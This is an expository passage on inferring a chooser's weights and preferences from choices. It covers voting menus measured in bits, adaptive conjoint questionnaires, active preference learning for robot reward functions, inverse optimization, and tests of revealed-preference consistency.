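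Suppose the voter is a linear chooser and all directions of the weight vector are equally likely. A vote for B is consistent with 17.2% of the directions, so it provides about 2.5 bits. A vote for A or C is consistent with 41.4% and provides about 1.3 bits. The average is 1.49 bits. No three-option menu can average more than log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a menu reaches that limit only if all its options are equally likely to be chosen.

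| What the observer assumes | Platform of B | Bits from a vote for B | Bits from a vote for A or C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any direction | (4,4) | 2.54 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| any direction | (6.83,6.83) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| neither weight is negative | (4,4) | 0.54 | 2.68 | 1.21 |
| neither weight is negative | (3.17,3.17) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

So the best place for B depends on what the observer already knows. In the second row, the three platforms are the corners of an equilateral triangle, which gives each party a third of all directions. In the last row, each party gets a third of the directions between "defence only" and "aid only". (These figures depend on the units, as the angles themselves do.)

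### Menus for weights and menus for types

The most informative menu about the weights may reveal little about which features matter. When B is at (6.83,6.83), it offers more of both kinds of spending than either rival. Someone who likes defence, aid or both would vote for it, so a vote for B doesn't rule out any type. If B is at (4,4) instead, a vote for it shows that both budgets matter to the voter.

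A choice excludes types when the menu offers opposing trade-offs, as A and C do for someone who chooses (4,4). Kops and colleagues show that some menus are informative in this way however we rotate the axes that describe the options. If the moves from the chosen option to two alternatives form an obtuse angle, they can't both fit into one orthant, so the choice excludes at least one single-feature type. The moves from B to A and from B to C form an angle of about 118 degrees, so the vote for B still excluded a type when the newspaper replaced the two budgets with their total and difference. That replacement amounts to rotating the axes and changing their scale.

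A triangle has at most one obtuse corner, so a ballot with three parties can guarantee this for at most one of the possible votes.

### Asking another question

After a vote for B, the scaled weight on defence, w₁, lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Offering the voter a choice between (1,0) and (0,1) splits this range at 0.5, because the first option scores w₁ and the second scores 1 − w₁. The observer can then choose the next pair so that the two options score equally when w₁ is at the midpoint of the remaining range. For example, a voter whose weights are (3,2) has a w₁ of 0.6 and would choose (1,0). That choice narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.8, so the next pair should tie at 0.65.

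| Options offered | They tie when w₁ is | The voter takes | Range left for w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0.5 | (1,0) | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| (7,0) and (0,13) | 0.65 | (0,13) | 0.5 to 0.65 |
| (17,0) and (0,23) | 0.575 | (17,0) | 0.575 to 0.65 |

Three answers have reduced the width of the range from 0.6 to 0.075. Adapting each question to the previous answer gives eight possible final ranges. If the observer had fixed all three questions in advance, they could have divided the range into only four parts, each 0.15 wide if the parts are equal.

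One choice from a larger menu can narrow the range just as much. Suppose a ballot has eight parties, and the best party for a linear voter changes at seven evenly spaced values of w₁. A single vote then also leaves a range 0.075 wide.

With infinitely many options, one choice can determine the weights exactly. Suppose a finance minister who maximises a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can choose any point in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 25 and picks (3,4). The best point on the disc lies in the direction of the weights, so the weights must be in the ratio 3 to 4. This minister prefers (3,4) to its neighbours, unlike the minister who chose a point on a straight edge. But the inference requires both the choice and the record of it to be perfectly accurate. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) show more generally, in *Preference Identification*, that a single choice from a large enough infinite set can in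 theory reveal a person's whole preference.

### Questionnaires that adapt to the answers

Market researchers use *conjoint analysis* to find out how much customers value each feature of a product, often by asking them to pick one of several hypothetical products. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, extend the idea of halving a range to many features. The weights that fit a respondent's answers so far form a many-sided region, and a good next question cuts it in two according to these criteria:

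1. No product on offer dominates another, since choosing the dominant one would reveal nothing.
2. Every possible answer makes the region smaller.
3. The answers are about equally likely.
4. The cut goes across the region's longest dimension, where the uncertainty is greatest.

The third criterion makes the region shrink fastest on average. If all the weights in the region are equally likely, a question that splits it in half always leaves half of it. A question that splits it into 90% and 10% leaves 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of it on average.

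To find such a question, the software approximates the region by an ellipsoid, because finding the longest line through a many-sided region takes too long when there are many features. It treats the weight vectors at the two ends of the ellipsoid's longest axis as two imaginary customers and calculates which product each would want most on a fixed budget. The respondent's choice between these products shows which imaginary customer they resemble more. For menus of four products, the software uses the two longest axes.

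Toubia and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents who each answered 16 questions, each offering four products. The table shows the error in the estimated weights, as a fraction of the average size of a weight, for respondents with fairly similar tastes.

| How the questions were chosen | Respondents who rarely err | Respondents who often err |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 0.446 | 1.027 |
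| fixed, balanced design | 0.692 | 0.964 |
| design based on a pretest | 0.769 | 1.018 |
| adapted to each respondent | 0.418 | 1.033 |

Adapting the questions works best when people answer accurately, because a mistake can make later questions narrow a range that excludes the true value. If the voter with a w₁ of 0.6 slips on the first question and takes (0,1), the range becomes 0.2 to 0.5. Two correct answers then narrow it to 0.425 to 0.5. The slip can't be detected from the answers, because each question offers only options that are best for some weights still in the range, so every sequence of answers is consistent.

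In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) modify the earlier polyhedral method so that an unexpected answer makes some weights less probable instead of ruling them out. Their version also lets the analyst start from a prior, whereas the earlier one implicitly treated all weights as equally likely.

### Questions people can answer

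Engineers use similar methods to teach robots what people want. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a person compares two ways of driving a car and says which is better. The algorithm selects each pair so that the answer will rule out as much as possible of the set of reward functions still under consideration. In a simulated driving task, this method approached the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't actively select their questions.

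The volume-removal criterion, which favours questions expected to rule out the most possibilities, can select questions that people can't answer. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues imagine a robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, the question that seems to halve the possibilities is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but most people couldn't tell the difference. They also prove that a menu of identical options achieves the highest possible score under this criterion, although the answer reveals nothing.

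They recommend choosing the question with the greatest expected information:

information = uncertainty about the answer − the chooser's own uncertainty.

The first term measures how uncertain the observer is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain, on average, someone who knew the chooser's weights would still be. With two identical options, both terms equal one bit, so the information is zero.

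If defence-only, balanced and aid-only voters are equally likely and follow the logit rule, a vote on the original ballot provides about 1.54 bits of information on average at precision 5, but only 0.58 bits at precision 1. At precision 1, the observer's uncertainty about the vote is 1.57 bits, but 0.99 bits of it come from the voter's own mistakes.

Larger stakes can make a question easier without changing where it splits the range. A voter with a w₁ of 0.6 and precision 1 picks (1,0) over (0,1) only 55% of the time, but picks (10,0) over (0,10) 88% of the time. In both pairs, the options tie at a w₁ of 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues' method learned faster in simulations than volume removal did, and people found its questions easier. The method can also subtract a penalty for each question and stop when no remaining question is worth asking.

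The observer may also be able to change the constraints under which someone chooses. Gupta and Zhang developed a method for picking the next set of constraints in inverse optimization. Each choice is consistent with a cone of possible weights, and only weights that lie in every cone explain all the choices. In tests on customer preferences and production costs, the method reduced the number of observations needed.

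### Several choices without a weighted sum

Kops and colleagues extend their theory of types to several choices by requiring that the same likes and dislikes explain all of them. The observer pools the moves the chooser could have made on each occasion. As with a single choice, the data rule out at least one type exactly when these moves don't all fit into one orthant.

Two votes that are uninformative separately can be informative when pooled. Suppose the voter chooses B over A in one vote and B over C in another. Neither vote alone excludes a type, because each menu has only two options. But the pooled moves are the same as on the original ballot, so together the votes show that both budgets matter. They don't show whether the voter wants the budgets to rise or fall, but a third vote, for (5,5) over (1,1), would.

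Further votes can also contradict the model. Suppose the voter chooses B from the original ballot and later chooses (3,3) from the menu {(1,1), (3,3), (5,5)}. Each vote rules out the two single-feature types. Someone who cares about both budgets would choose B only if they liked both or disliked both, since otherwise A or C would be better on both budgets. They would choose (3,3) only if they liked one and disliked the other, since otherwise (5,5) or (1,1) would be better. No fixed set of likes and dislikes fits both votes.

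A voter who thinks 3.5 is the right increase for each budget could have cast both votes. Unless the voter's tastes changed or they made a mistake, the two votes together show that this voter does not see more of each feature as always better or always worse. The vote for B alone could not test that assumption.

Sometimes, too, no single weighted sum can explain both of a chooser's choices, as when a minister who can choose any point in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 25 picks (5,0) one year and (0,5) the next.

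| Choice | Possible types | What the minister must like |
|---|---|---|
| (5,0) | defence only, or both | defence |
| (0,5) | aid only, or both | aid |
| both choices | both | defence and aid |

Only the type that cares about both budgets remains. Yet, as in the earlier disc example, no linear chooser with two nonzero weights would pick either point. The minister might put defence first one year and aid first the next, using the other budget only to break ties. When a single choice from a convex menu leaves only one type, a weighted sum can always explain that type.

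With several choices, the proven sufficient and necessary conditions for identifying exactly one type differ. Kops and colleagues prove that when every menu has full dimension, exactly one type remains if the pooled moves satisfy the single-choice condition. But when only one type remains, they can prove only that the pooled moves together with their mixtures satisfy it. The distinction matters because such a mixture may not be available on any single menu. Unlike a linear chooser, a voter who merely likes both kinds of spending can refuse a move of (+4,−1) on one occasion and (−1,+4) on another, yet accept their sum, (+3,+3).

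### Seeing the same choice again

Repeating the same menu adds much less than changing it. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, study someone who makes the same decision many times while an observer records it imprecisely. Their method averages the records and finds the nearest decision that could be optimal. If σ is the typical size of a recording error, the expected error in the estimated decision after K records is at most

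2σ / √K.

With a σ of 1, that is 0.2 after 100 records and 0.02 after 10,000. So if the minister with the four-sided menu keeps choosing B, the observer can eventually become almost certain that the choice is (4,4). But the weights that explain (4,4) are the same after 10,000 records as after one accurate record.

Ahmadi and colleagues also give a reason for Gupta and Zhang's assumption that the true decision is at a corner. If the weights come from a continuous distribution and the menu is a bounded, flat-sided figure, the chance that two options tie for best is zero. Under their assumptions, the probability that rounding the estimate to a corner finds the right one approaches 1 as records accumulate. When it does find the right corner, the observer knows the full cone of possible weights.

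Repeated observations are more useful when the variation comes from the chooser rather than from the recording. Under the logit rule with precision 1, a balanced voter picks A and C about 15% of the time each, while a voter with weights (0.6, 0.4) picks A about 24% of the time and C about 9%. Over many independent votes on the same ballot, these frequencies would reveal the weights. But this works only if the observer knows the rule that generates the voter's errors, and it doesn't work for a voter who always chooses B.

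### When enough choices reveal a whole preference

Even an unlimited number of different menus may not be enough to reveal a chooser's preferences. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2017, revised 2020), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert consider an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, one pair of options after another. In one example, the options are numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob always prefers the larger number, but Alice never offers him 0.

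Suppose the smallest number Alice has offered Bob so far is 0.001. His choices then also fit a preference under which 0 is as good as 1, the options get worse from 0 to 0.001, and they improve again from there. Offering smaller numbers rules out this preference, but a similar one with an earlier turning point always fits. However many finite experiments Alice runs, some preference that fits the data assigns 0 a completely wrong value.

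Chambers and colleagues prove that Alice's estimates converge to Bob's true preference, whichever fitting preference she picks at each stage, if the following conditions hold:

- The options she uses come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually offers every pair of them.
- Every preference she considers is continuous and *locally strict*. This means that if x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y of which the first is strictly better.
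- The class of preferences she considers is *closed*, so that a sequence of preferences in it can't converge to one outside it.

Local strictness rules out whole regions of indifference. The third condition fails in the example if Alice considers every locally strict preference, because preferences with earlier and earlier turning points converge to one that isn't locally strict. Linear choosers with nonzero weights satisfy the last two conditions, so enough well-chosen pairs would reveal the voter's weights, up to scale, to any desired accuracy.

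A second theorem allows Bob to make mistakes. Alice draws the options at random and picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest of his choices. Her estimates still converge to the truth, provided that exact ties have zero probability and Bob is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. She doesn't need to know how often he errs or whether he follows the logit rule, only that he errs less than half the time. The voter who always takes the lowest score violates this condition, so more data would make Alice more confident of the opposite of what that voter wants.

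### Whether a random chooser would pass

Further choices can also be used to test whether someone has consistent preferences. Passing a test is weak evidence if almost anyone would pass. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the *power* of a revealed-preference test by how often random choices would fail it. A single purchase from a linear budget set cannot violate GARP, so a test based on one has zero power.

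Two purchases can give the test some power. Take the earlier shopper, who first has 10 to spend at prices (1,1) and then 16 at prices (2,1). The two budget lines cross at (6,4). Someone who picks a point on each line at random violates GARP if they buy less than 6 of the first good on the first occasion and more than 6 on the second. The probabilities are 6/10 and 2/8, so the test's power, the chance that a random chooser fails it, is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%.

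With two goods and two budgets, the chance that random choices conflict is always below 25%, and it is zero if the budget lines don't cross. A convincing test therefore needs more purchases, from budgets whose lines cross where random choices often conflict.

The best questions for learning about the weights can be useless for testing consistency. The three questions that narrowed w₁ to between 0.575 and 0.65 couldn't test consistency, because each pair of options tied at a weight that was still in the range when the question was asked. To test the voter, the observer could add a choice between (3,0) and (0,7), which tie at w₁ = 0.7. A linear chooser who answered the earlier questions accurately must take (0,7), so that answer can't narrow the range, but a random chooser would pick (3,0) half the time.
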